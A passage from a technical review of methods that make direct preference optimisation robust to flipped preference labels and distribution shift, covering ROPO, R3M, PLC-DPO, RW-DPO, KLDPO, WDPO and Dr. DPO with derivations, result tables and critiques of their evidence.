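| −5 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Random label flips do not change the preference probabilities that minimise ROPO's bounded term, as long as the flip rate is below one half. But those probabilities are all 0% or 100%, so the term turns a 60–40 split in taste into a unanimous preference. Liang and colleagues keep some of the ordinary DPO loss partly because its less extreme probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities.

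ROPO also drops pairs during training. It chooses weights between 0 and 1, with a fixed total, to minimise the weighted loss. The solution gives the lowest-loss pairs a weight of 1 and the rest 0, so in practice the method removes the fifth of pairs with the highest loss, trains again and repeats. To avoid losing their prompts, it samples new responses to each one, treats them as worse than the original responses, and adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss. In a test on TL;DR with added label flips, 60% of the highest-loss fifth had flipped labels under ROPO's loss, compared with 34% under DPO's.

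Liang and colleagues measured what each part of ROPO contributes on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised Mistral's win rate from DPO's 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding resampling lowered it slightly to 87.7%. With no added flips, the new loss lowered the win rate from 90.6% to 89.2%, and only resampling brought it above DPO, to 91.1%. On TL;DR, ROPO led DPO by 16 points with no added flips, more than the 13 points DPO lost when 40% of labels were flipped, so correcting errors is unlikely to account for the whole lead.

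R3M raised Llama-2-7B's win rate against its starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries, again without added flips. It gave a positive shift to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. These shares are poor estimates of the error rate because λ determines how easily a pair receives a shift. Audits of HH-RLHF have estimated that about 15% or more of its labels are wrong.

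The theory behind R3M covers only rare errors. If s of n labels are wrong, the bound on the squared reward error contains a term proportional to s/n, which vanishes only if the share of wrong labels shrinks as the dataset grows. The theorem also sets the penalty to the equivalent of λ = 1 in the formula above, where every shift is zero. It therefore describes ordinary training on bounded rewards and does not show that the shifts help.

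### Sorting labels into clean, flipped and tied

A contradicted label could still be useful if training reversed it. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each label as clean, flipped or tied, and use the current margin to decide how much weight each possibility gets. The method first standardises the margin with a running mean and standard deviation:

z = (m − running mean) / running standard deviation

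It then gives the three states scores of b₁ + z/τ₁ for clean, b₂ − z/τ₁ for flipped and b₃ − |z|/τ₂ for tied, where the b and τ terms are constants. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives three weights, q_clean, q_flip and q_tie, which add up to one. The corrected loss is

q_clean · φ(m) + q_flip · φ(−m) + q_tie · log(1 + exp(|m|))

The tie loss pulls the margin towards zero from either side. Cho and colleagues blend this corrected loss with ordinary DPO. The share k of the corrected loss is zero during warm-up and later depends on how clearly one state dominates.

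Because φ(−m) = φ(m) + m, the blended loss for a single pair is φ(m) + k(q_flip + q_tie)m when m is positive and φ(m) + k · q_flip · m when m is negative. PLC-DPO is therefore conservative DPO with a separate flip rate for each pair. It reverses the direction of training on a contradicted pair only if k · q_flip exceeds σ(−m), which is always more than one half when m is negative. Otherwise it weakens the update.

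Because it subtracts the mean, the method can rate a label as more likely to be flipped than clean even when the model ranks the pair the same way as the label. For example, if the starting scores are equal, the average margin is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, this happens to a pair with a margin of 0.5, which has z = −1.

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 80 questions of Vicuna-Bench. An automatic judge compared each method's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons, ROPO 56.9% and rDPO 26.9%. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5%, against 55.5% for rDPO and 46.7% for ROPO. ROPO's lowest win rate was 12.7%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged models with 7 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO and ROPO had nearly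 equal win rates (56.8% and 56.5%).

The full method's average win rate on four benchmarks was 59.0%. It fell to 51.6% without the flipped state, to 57.6% without the tied state, and to 48.9%, worse than DPO, without the warm-up and the confidence rule. A model's margins are uninformative early in training, so correcting labels from the first step can reinforce arbitrary guesses.

The tied state helps with artificial ties but is barely sensitive to human disagreement. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with ones whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. On MultiPref, the average q_tie was 0.081 for pairs where annotators were unanimous and 0.090 for pairs where they disagreed.

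### Learning the weights

Qu and colleagues let a small neural network choose each pair's weight. Their starting point is a formula for what weighting can correct. Suppose one response wins a share q of recorded comparisons, and labels in its favour have weight g₁ while labels against it have weight g₂. Weighted DPO then learns a margin of

log[q/(1 − q)] + log(g₁/g₂)

Flipped labels had reduced the 90% preference to 74%, and restoring it would require giving labels for the popular answer about 3.2 times the weight of the others.

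The network takes the difference and the sum of the two implicit rewards as input and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Methods of this kind normally train the network on a small set of clean labels, but Qu and colleagues use a consistency test instead. They translate a prompt into Chinese and back into English, which should change the wording but not the preference. After a trial training step with the current weights, they record which response the model prefers for the original prompt, provided its confidence is at least 60%. They then adjust the network so that the model is more likely to prefer the same response for the reworded prompt.

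That adjustment requires knowing how each training pair affects the consistency score, which would normally involve second-order gradients. The method approximates the effect by moving the model's parameters slightly in two opposite directions and comparing the pair's loss after each move.

With 20% of labels flipped on TL;DR, the network gave unflipped pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. The gap shrank as more labels were flipped, and on HH-RLHF with 40% flipped the averages were 0.52 and 0.50. Even there, the trained Llama-2-7B model's win rate against DPO was 24 percentage points higher than its loss rate, so identifying flips can explain little of that result. On TL;DR, using σ(m) as a fixed weight worked about as well as the network with 30% of labels flipped, but at 40% its win rate was only 49.4%, compared with 61.1% for the network.

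Consistency is also a weaker standard than correctness. A model that always prefers the longer response will usually choose the same response after translation, so the test would favor weights that preserve this bias.

### Penalised reliability weights

RW-DPO, from Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, gives each pair its own reliability weight w in the exact likelihood:

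P(recorded label) = wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the label uninformative and 0 reverses it. Setting w = 1 − ε for every pair gives the exact likelihood with one flip rate. With a free weight for each pair, however, the model could explain any label by distrusting it. RW-DPO therefore charges a penalty based on u = −log w, which is zero for a fully trusted label:

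penalty = λu − u²/(2a) if u ≤ aλ, and aλ²/2 if u is larger

The penalty rises steeply with the first small loss of trust, so most weights stay at exactly 1. Beyond u = aλ, further distrust adds no penalty, so a weight can fall to 0.

The update alternates with DPO training. It first divides the pair's margin by a robust measure of how widely recent margins vary, giving z. Unlike PLC-DPO, it does not subtract the mean, so z is negative only when the model contradicts the label. If z is zero or positive, w is 1. Otherwise, let t = tanh(|z|/2) and v = max{λ + log(w_old)/a, 0}. The new weight is

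w = min{1, v(1 + t) / [2t(1 + v)]}

When v = 0, this formula gives w = 0. On the first pass, w_old is 1, and the weight falls below 1 only if z is less than −log(1 + λ). Repeating the update lowers v, so a distrusted pair's weight can fall further before it settles. The table uses the settings from the paper's language-model test and assumes that the spread of margins is 1, so m = z.

| Margin | Reliability weight w | DPO gradient weight | RW-DPO gradient weight |
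|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| −2 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| −3 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

With these settings, the reliability weight w never falls below about 0.54, so RW-DPO does not reverse any labels. But a weight slightly above one half leaves almost no gradient, which nearly drops the pair. Another configuration in the paper's simulations reverses the label of any pair with z below −1.87.

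### What a single label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how well any method can detect flips from one label per pair. Suppose the true margin d is known, so that an unflipped label favours the better response with probability σ(|d|). If the recorded label favours the worse response, it may be a flip, or the annotator may really have preferred that response this time. When flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it contradicts the true margin. Its error rate is

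1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

This gives an error rate of 27% at d = 1 and 5% at d = 3. A real detector does worse, because it has to estimate d from a model trained on the same uncertain labels.

At lower flip rates, a contradiction is weaker evidence of a flip. By Bayes' rule, a contradicting label is then more likely flipped than not only if |d| exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε), which is also the cap on margins in conservative DPO. At a flip rate of 20%, that threshold is 1.4. For pairs with smaller true margins, most labels that favour the worse response are real choices, and reversing them adds more errors than it removes.

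Finding every flip is much harder than finding most of them. If n pairs all have margin d, even the best detector makes an expected n/(1 + exp(|d|)) mistakes, a number that disappears only if margins grow at least as fast as log n. For a dataset of 19,852 pairs, log n is 9.9, and a margin that large corresponds to a preference probability of 99.995%. If every true margin were 3, the detector would misclassify about 940 pairs. Luo and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of pairs have bounded margins, the chance of recovering all the flips falls to zero as the dataset grows.

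The guarantees for RW-DPO apply to a simplified linear model. In that model, even when a fixed share of labels is flipped, the method recovers the direction of people's preferences and identifies the flipped labels whose margins are large enough, provided that the initial DPO fit points in roughly the right direction. The guarantees do not cover the settings used in the language-model test.

### Why the corrected models win

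Luo and colleagues tested the methods on a Qwen2.5-1.5B model with 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random and trained for two passes through the data. A Skywork reward model then compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally good. The researchers gave rDPO and conservative DPO the true rate of added flips.

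| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO beat DPO trained on the original labels at every flip rate, even though RW-DPO lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the others. Flipped pairs made up 24% of the pairs it down-weighted at a flip rate of 10%, 40% at 20% and 50% at 30%.

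These figures are too low to explain the gain. At the highest flip rate, removing every flagged pair would have reduced the share of flipped labels from 30% to 26%. Judging by DPO's results in the table, that should add about 3 points, but RW-DPO beat DPO by 20.6. The flips it flags may do more harm than average, since they conflict most with the model's predictions, but that effect would have to be very large.

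PLC-DPO's result supports the same conclusion. Luo and colleagues recomputed its corrections from the final model and found that they applied almost equally to flipped and unflipped pairs. The corrections may have been better targeted earlier in training. Still, PLC-DPO matched RW-DPO's average win rate.

One likely explanation is that both methods favour pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the label. Selective DPO showed that selecting such pairs can improve a model even on data with no added label errors.

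Faster progress in training may also contribute. After one pass with no added flips, RW-DPO's win rate was 48.8% and DPO's was 37.8%, both measured against DPO after two passes. After the second pass, the gap had shrunk from 11.0 points to 2.8. DPO could therefore gain much of RW-DPO's early advantage by training longer. Giving contradicted pairs less weight can make the other margins grow faster, much as a higher learning rate or a different β might.

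Methods with higher win rates did not rank preferences more accurately. At a flip rate of 30%, RW-DPO ranked 61.2% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.3% for DPO and 66.9% for conservative DPO, which had the lowest win rate. Two comparisons would help separate the explanations. One is DPO with β and training length tuned at each flip rate. The other is a version of RW-DPO that discounts equally contradicted pairs whether or not they are flips. For the second, the experimenters know which labels they flipped, so they could restore full weight to the wrongly flagged pairs and measure how much of the gain remains.

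### When errors depend on content

All of these language-model tests flip labels at random, which is unusually convenient because the response that was preferred more often stays ahead. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, RW-DPO cut the relative error in the estimated preference parameters from 0.63 to 0.38. Almost all of the improvement was in the estimated strength of the preferences. The direction of the estimated parameters, which determines how the model ranks responses, was 21.9 degrees from the true direction with DPO and 21.7 degrees with RW-DPO.

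Real errors often follow a pattern. *RE-PO* (2026) lists inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise and low-effort feedback among their causes, and each of these affects some kinds of comparison more than others. Luo and colleagues simulated such a pattern by concentrating flips on pairs with a feature irrelevant to the true preference. When that feature had a skewed distribution, the flips changed the direction of the learned preference as well as its strength. The average error in direction was 33.9 degrees with DPO, 32.4 with RW-DPO and 8.8 with correct labels, so RW-DPO closed only about 6% of the gap. At a flip rate of 40%, no method recovered the direction.

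Careless mistakes on obvious comparisons are easier to find. When the simulation flipped labels only on pairs with true margins of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the other pairs. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the other pairs.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on simulated robots with three patterns of error. In the first, mistakes were most common when two behaviours were almost equally good. In the second, a short-sighted judge gave too much weight to the end of each clip. In the third, the judge reversed the clearest comparisons. R3M beat ordinary reward learning in nearly every case. For one robot under the first pattern, ordinary reward learning reached 41% of the performance achieved with the true reward, and R3M reached 65%. The third pattern was the most damaging. At its highest error rate, ordinary reward learning reached 8–21% and R3M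 16–26%, depending on the robot.

Systematic errors are especially hard to correct when they outnumber correct labels on some kind of prompt. Suppose the shorter response is better for 1,000 editing requests, but hurried annotators choose the longer one in 700 of them. DPO trains the model to favour longer edits, which contradicts the other 300 labels, so ROPO and RW-DPO would discount those correct labels as probable errors. rDPO with ε = 0.2 would strengthen the wrong preference from 70% to 83%. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem in their linear model. If flips consistently follow another direction, DPO moves towards it and RW-DPO stays near it.

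A developer could instead estimate the flip probability from measurable features, such as response length or the time an annotator spent. This works only if the model of the errors is right. When length affects both people's real preferences and their mistakes, the developer can't tell from the labels alone how much of a 70% preference for longer answers is genuine. Finding out takes other evidence, such as careful relabelling of a sample.

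Preferences of an under-represented group create the same ambiguity. Suppose 15% of the labels come from people who consistently prefer the response that everyone else rejects. Without annotator identities, their labels look the same as random flips at a 15% rate. rDPO with ε = 0.15 would learn a 100% preference from the recorded 85% majority, and the per-pair methods would discount the minority's labels once the model had learned the majority's preferences. Conservative DPO would preserve the most disagreement, with a learned preference of about 75%, but only because it weakens every preference. Having the same people label the pairs again could help separate the two cases, since they should often correct accidental flips but mostly repeat settled preferences.

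## Worst-case training over the whole preference distribution

Label-correction methods assume some recorded preferences are wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead guards against distribution shift. A developer who doesn't know how deployment will differ from the training data can define a range of plausible distributions and train the model on the one where it currently performs worst.

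### The adversary and its budget

With the DPO loss, the problem is

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[φ(m)], subject to D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

Here θ is the model's parameters, P is the training distribution, Q is another distribution over preference pairs, and D measures how far apart P and Q are. The ambiguity set contains every Q within radius ρ of P. People often picture the inner maximisation as an adversary who picks the Q in that set with the highest expected loss for the current model. The developer then adjusts θ to lower that loss, and the adversary picks again.

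The radius ρ limits how far the adversary can move Q from P. At ρ = 0, Q must equal P and the problem is ordinary DPO. A larger radius covers more of the shifts that could happen, along with many that never will, and guarding against all of them reduces performance somewhat on the training distribution. The training data can't determine the right radius, which depends on how much the deployment distribution differs from P.

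The choice of D determines what the adversary can do. Under the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and total variation, it can only reweight the samples within its budget. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain this limit for divergences of this kind in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. For example, the adversary could make editing requests ten times as common, but it couldn't add any to a dataset that has none. Under the Wasserstein distance, it can also move pairs to new points nearby. All three sets treat a pair's prompt, responses and label as one unit, while narrower sets restrict the adversary to labels or groups.

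For example, four pairs with implicit margins of 3, 1, 0 and −2 have losses of 0.05, 0.31, 0.69 and 2.13, which average 0.80.

### Kullback–Leibler sets: reweighting by loss

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, develop two robust versions of DPO. The first, KLDPO, uses the KL divergence. If the adversary gives pair i a weight of qᵢ in place of the usual 1/n, the divergence is

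D(Q, P) = Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ)

To find the worst weights, charge the adversary a price τ per unit of divergence, so that it maximises Σ qᵢφᵢ − τ Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ). Setting the derivative to zero gives log(n qᵢ) = φᵢ/τ + constant. The weights must add up to one, so

qᵢ = exp(φᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ/τ)

This is exponential tilting with a positive sign. Because exp(−φ(m)) = σ(m), setting τ = 1 makes each pair's weight inversely proportional to the probability the model assigns to its label. The four pairs get weights of 0.08, 0.11, 0.16 and 0.66, which raises the expected loss from 0.80 to 1.54. Each weight multiplies DPO's gradient weight σ(−m), so the contradicted pair's share of the total gradient weight rises from 52% in DPO to 84% in KLDPO.

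KLDPO takes little more compute than DPO, since it reuses losses that DPO already computes, but the practical algorithm differs from the exact problem in several ways. In the exact problem, τ takes the value that puts Q at distance ρ, so it changes as the losses change. Xu and colleagues fix τ instead, so the effective radius varies during training. The radius is zero at the start, when every loss is log 2 and all the weights are equal. With the four example pairs, τ = 1 corresponds to a radius of 0.38.

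A fixed τ also has to suit the scale of the losses. Some of the paper's experiments with Llama models used τ = 0.005, which gives a pair 7.4 times the weight of another whose loss is only 0.01 lower.

The algorithm computes the weights within a batch of 64 or 128 pairs, so the adversary can't move weight from an easy batch to a hard one. Xu and colleagues subtract the average loss before exponentiating, and they gather losses from every processor to make that average less noisy. The subtraction cancels out if the code normalises the weights to sum to 1, so gathering the losses helps only if the code omits normalisation. Without normalisation, the weights average more than 1 whenever the losses differ, and KLDPO increases the total gradient as well as redistributing it.

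### Wasserstein sets: penalising sensitivity

The second method, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples in one distribution must move, at minimum, to turn it into another. The algorithm uses the version that takes the root mean square of the distances moved.

For a small budget, the worst case has a simple approximation. Moving pair i by a small distance δᵢ in the most harmful direction raises its loss by about δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pair itself. The adversary therefore maximises the average of δᵢgᵢ while keeping the average of δᵢ² at or below ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the most it can gain is ρ times the root mean square of the gᵢ, so the worst-case loss is approximately

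average of φᵢ + ρ · √(average of gᵢ²)

WDPO adds this penalty to the DPO loss to keep the loss stable when the input changes slightly, whereas KLDPO trains the model to do better on pairs it currently gets wrong.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the words. Xu and colleagues instead use the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens. This substitution doesn't help with labels, which are also discrete, so in practice the adversary can perturb the embeddings of a prompt or response but can't change which response is labeled as preferred.

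The team also drops the square root, because averaging over a few pairs per processor made the penalty unstable. The loss on one pair becomes φ(m) + ρ₀g², where the constant ρ₀ replaces the radius. They justify this as an upper bound, but the bound holds only when the average squared gradient exceeds 1.

The gradient of the loss is σ(−m) times the gradient of the margin. If s is the length of the latter, the weight with which training pushes up the margin is

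σ(−m) · [1 + 2ρ₀s²σ(m)σ(−m)]

For a given sensitivity s, the increase over DPO is proportionally largest at m = 0 and shrinks as m moves away from 0 in either direction. WDPO thus emphasises uncertain pairs more than strongly contradicted ones, while also reducing s. As a result, it emphasises flipped labels less than KLDPO does.

WDPO differentiates twice, once with respect to the embeddings and once with respect to the parameters. Because of the extra computation, Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their 8-billion-parameter model. The approximation becomes exact as the dataset grows only if ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, a condition that suits sampling error better than a lasting difference between two populations.

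### Total variation: moving weight to the worst pair

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) measures distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in weight. A radius of 0.2 lets the adversary move 20% of the total weight. To maximize the average loss, the adversary takes that weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and gives it all to the pair with the highest loss. The four example pairs then get weights of 0.05, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.45.

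The weights are much more uneven in realistic batches. With 64 pairs and ρ = 0.2, the highest-loss pair gets about 14 times the average weight and the twelve easiest pairs get zero weight, so a single flipped label could dominate the batch. KLDPO spreads the extra weight over all the difficult pairs, at least when τ is not too small.

Mandal and colleagues apply this rule to DPO and to both stages of reward-based training. For DPO and the reward model, the algorithm draws a batch, finds the worst-case weights with a general-purpose optimiser, and takes a weighted gradient step. In the reinforcement learning stage, the adversary instead gives more weight to prompts where the language model's responses have the lowest reward after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

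Comparing rewards across prompts is questionable because, under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes no preference probability. Preference data alone therefore don't determine which prompts have low rewards. The adversary may focus on prompts that the reward model happens to score low, regardless of the quality of the responses.

The theory for this stage covers natural policy gradient, which rescales each update by how strongly the parameters affect the model's output probabilities. The experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a more common method, and multiply its estimates of each response's advantage by the adversary's weights. The theorems for the reward model and DPO assume linear rewards or policies. In these theorems, halving the target error takes about four times as many steps, each with about four times as many pairs.

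### Tests on shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues first tested their methods on GPT-2, a small model, by having it continue short texts. A classifier scored each continuation for anger and fear, and the training labels came from a mixture that weighted anger at 0.1 and fear at 0.9. The team then evaluated the models on mixtures that gave anger more and more weight. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as anger's weight increased. WDPO and KLDPO stayed nearly level and outperformed DPO on the shifted mixtures. This held whether the scores were added or multiplied.

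A second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that gives separate scores for qualities such as honesty, complexity and coherence. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote two responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, and the team used an equal mixture of two ArmoRM scores to label the preferred one. After four passes through the data, the team evaluated the models on five scores, at least three of which had not been used for the labels. WDPO and KLDPO both beat DPO on all five, for each of three training mixtures. They also held up better than DPO in further tests, where the team trained on an equal mixture and gradually shifted the evaluation towards one score or the other.

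These controlled shifts are a clear test of the idea because their size and direction are known. But the ArmoRM gains look too uniform to come from robustness alone. DRO should normally give up some performance on the training objective to do better elsewhere, yet the robust methods beat DPO even on correctness and helpfulness, the two scores combined in one training mixture. In another experiment, the same team found that DPO did best after two passes, so the four passes used here may have caused overfitting that the robust losses happened to limit.

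Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning. They tested DPO on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on two other datasets, HHH Alignment and MT-Bench. The first row shows ordinary training.

| Radius ρ | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH | DPO, MT-Bench |
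|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

For reward models, a small radius improved accuracy by less than a point, about the size of the standard error, and a large one sharply reduced it. At a radius of ρ = 0.2, accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. The most striking gain, 23.4 points on one reasoning subset at ρ = 0.4, comes from a single run. Across five runs at that radius, reasoning accuracy averaged 52.1%, well below ordinary training.

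The DPO results are better but harder to explain. The score on Unified-Feedback, the training distribution, rose steadily with the radius. Ordinary DPO already minimises the average loss on that distribution, so protection against shift can't account for the improvement. Concentrating on the hardest pairs may have made training faster or ranking more accurate. On MT-Bench, the gain peaked at 3.3 points. On HHH Alignment, the gain never exceeded 1.4 points, and the largest radius lowered the score by 4.7.

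With PPO, a radius of 0.1 raised the HHH score from 66.9 to 68.1 and the MT-Bench score from 59.9 to 61.6. Most other radii changed the scores by less than a point.

### How much data robust training needs

Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the distance between the parameters learned from n preference pairs and those learned from unlimited data from the same source. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) for DPO and n^(−1/4) for WDPO and KLDPO. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many pairs with DPO and 16 times as many with the robust methods.

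The slower n^(−1/4) rate comes from an indirect proof. The worst-case loss measured on n pairs differs from its true value by an amount of order n^(−1/2). Under the paper's assumptions, the loss rises at least quadratically as the parameters move away from the optimum, so the *squared* distance between the estimated and optimal parameters is at most of the same order, and the distance itself is at most of order n^(−1/4). The proof for DPO gets a bound of order n^(−1/2) on the distance directly from the gradient, which is an average of independent terms. This is harder with DRO because the adversary's weights depend on the whole sample.

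The bounds depend on two main assumptions. The first is a log-linear policy, in which π(y | x) is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)) for a fixed list of features ψ. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes its internal features as well as the weights on them.

The second is coverage across the ambiguity set. For every Q in the set, the matrix

E_Q[(ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂))(ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₂))ᵀ]

must have eigenvalues of at least some λ > 0. This means that the two responses must still differ in every direction of feature space after any change the adversary is allowed to make. Suppose only editing requests provide information about one feature, and they make up 2% of the data. Removing them entirely costs a KL divergence of log(1/0.98), or about 0.02. Any larger radius breaks the assumption, although protecting a rare kind of request may be the reason for using DRO.

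For KLDPO, the bound on the squared distance also contains the factor exp(L/(2τ_min)), where L is the largest possible loss and τ_min is the lowest possible value of the exact Lagrange multiplier. L must be at least log 2, the loss at zero margin. If τ_min were 0.005, the value that Xu and colleagues set in some experiments, the factor would exceed 10³⁰ and the bound would be too large to be useful for any real dataset.

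In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2025) identify a gap in these proofs. The proofs bound the error at parameters fixed in advance, then apply the result to parameters chosen from the data. Closing the gap requires a bound that holds for all parameters at once, which makes the dependence on the number of features d explicit.

For their own method, DRO-REBEL, Sahu and Wells also obtain a distance of order √(d/n), the same dependence on n as ordinary DPO. DRO-REBEL samples new responses during training and uses a squared loss, instead of the logistic one, to fit the change in their log-probabilities to differences in reward. In their introduction, they extend this faster rate to WDPO and KLDPO, but in their conclusion they only conjecture it for DPO losses. The n^(−1/4) rate is therefore better read as a limitation of one proof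 than as an established consequence of robustness. Both analyses concern exact worst-case problems, so their rates may not hold for the approximations that developers run.

### Dr. DPO tilts the other way

The group that developed β-DPO has also proposed a method called Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present it as optimisation against worst-case pairs, but their equations describe the most favourable case. They write h for the log-likelihood of a label, log σ(m), and begin with

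max over Q of E_Q[h], subject to D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

Since h = −φ(m), maximising the expected log-likelihood is the same as minimising the expected loss. The best weights follow from the KLDPO derivation with the sign reversed. With a price β′ on KL divergence, they are proportional to exp(h/β′), and the maximum is β′ log E[exp(h/β′)] over the training data. Changing the sign turns this into a loss to minimise:

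loss = −β′ log E[exp(−φ(m)/β′)]

Training then chooses θ to reduce this loss further. Both θ and Q therefore lower the loss, whereas in DRO Q raises it and θ lowers it. The table compares the weights for the four example pairs, with τ = β′ = 1.

| Implicit margin m | Loss | KLDPO weight | Dr. DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
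| −2 | 2.13 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

The ambiguity set always includes the original distribution, so the worst-case expected loss can't be lower than the original 0.80. Dr. DPO's weights lower it to 0.38, so they don't give a worst case. When these weights are multiplied by σ(−m), the contradicted pair supplies 18% of the total gradient weight, compared with 52% in DPO. The pair at m = 0 supplies the most, at 42%, so the model still learns more from uncertain pairs than from those it already fits well.

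Wu and colleagues' own illustration has the same problem. It has one clean pair with a log-likelihood of −0.1 and one flipped pair with −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, their weights are about 2 and 0. They describe these weights as a worst-case distribution, although the weighting reduces the total loss (the negative log-likelihood) from 1.1 to 0.2. Their theoretical guarantee is also an upper bound on the log-likelihood, so it doesn't limit how large the loss can be.

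The same paper interprets ordinary DPO as a form of DRO around the reference model, with β inversely related to the radius. Here too, the maximisation selects responses with high rewards, so the distribution is favourable. The interpretation is still useful in practice because it predicts that a poor reference model calls for a smaller β, which lets training move further from it. When Wu and colleagues added rejected responses to the supervised fine-tuning that preceded DPO, the best β fell as the share of those responses grew.

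### Dr. DPO with flipped labels

Calling Dr. DPO worst-case training is misleading, but its weights are well suited to flipped labels. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with some labels flipped at random, then measured how often the model's rankings of test pairs matched the labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
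| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO led DPO by 2.6 points without added flips and by 3.6 points with 40% of the pairs flipped, so most of its advantage was present without added noise. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors already in HH-RLHF, which is plausible given the audits of that dataset. Experiments with Selective DPO and RW-DPO suggest that favouring pairs the model already fits can also improve training for reasons other than label errors.

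GPT-4 also compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO won 61.7% of comparisons, rDPO 53.5% and DPO 49.0%. But Dr. DPO won only 56.7% with no labels flipped. Flipping labels shouldn't improve a model by five points, so these win rates must reflect chance or something other than label quality. In a separate comparison on Llama-2-13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7%, rDPO 60.5% and DPO 59.1%.

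The method needs one extra line of code and no estimate of the flip rate, but its results depend on the parameter β′. A very large β′ gives ordinary DPO, and a very small one leaves only the pairs with the lowest losses. Wu and colleagues found that the best value fell as flips became more common, and they recommend a default of 1.

### Matching the tilt to the problem

Blanchet and colleagues draw this distinction in more general terms, based on the order of events. A distribution shift happens after training, so the developer prepares for the worst case by solving a min-max problem. Corruption happens before training, so the developer can try to undo it by searching near the observed data for a cleaner distribution. This search leads to a min-min problem, which is the form Dr. DPO takes.

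The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that this optimistic version reproduces many estimators from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with outliers. It also traces the term "distributional robustness" to the statistician Peter Huber, who applied it to outliers, which may help explain why one name now covers opposite methods. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) calls the optimistic version the antithesis of a robust formulation, because it is justified by its resemblance to established estimators and not by a guarantee derived in advance. This applies to Dr. DPO, which may work well against flipped labels but has no worst-case guarantee.

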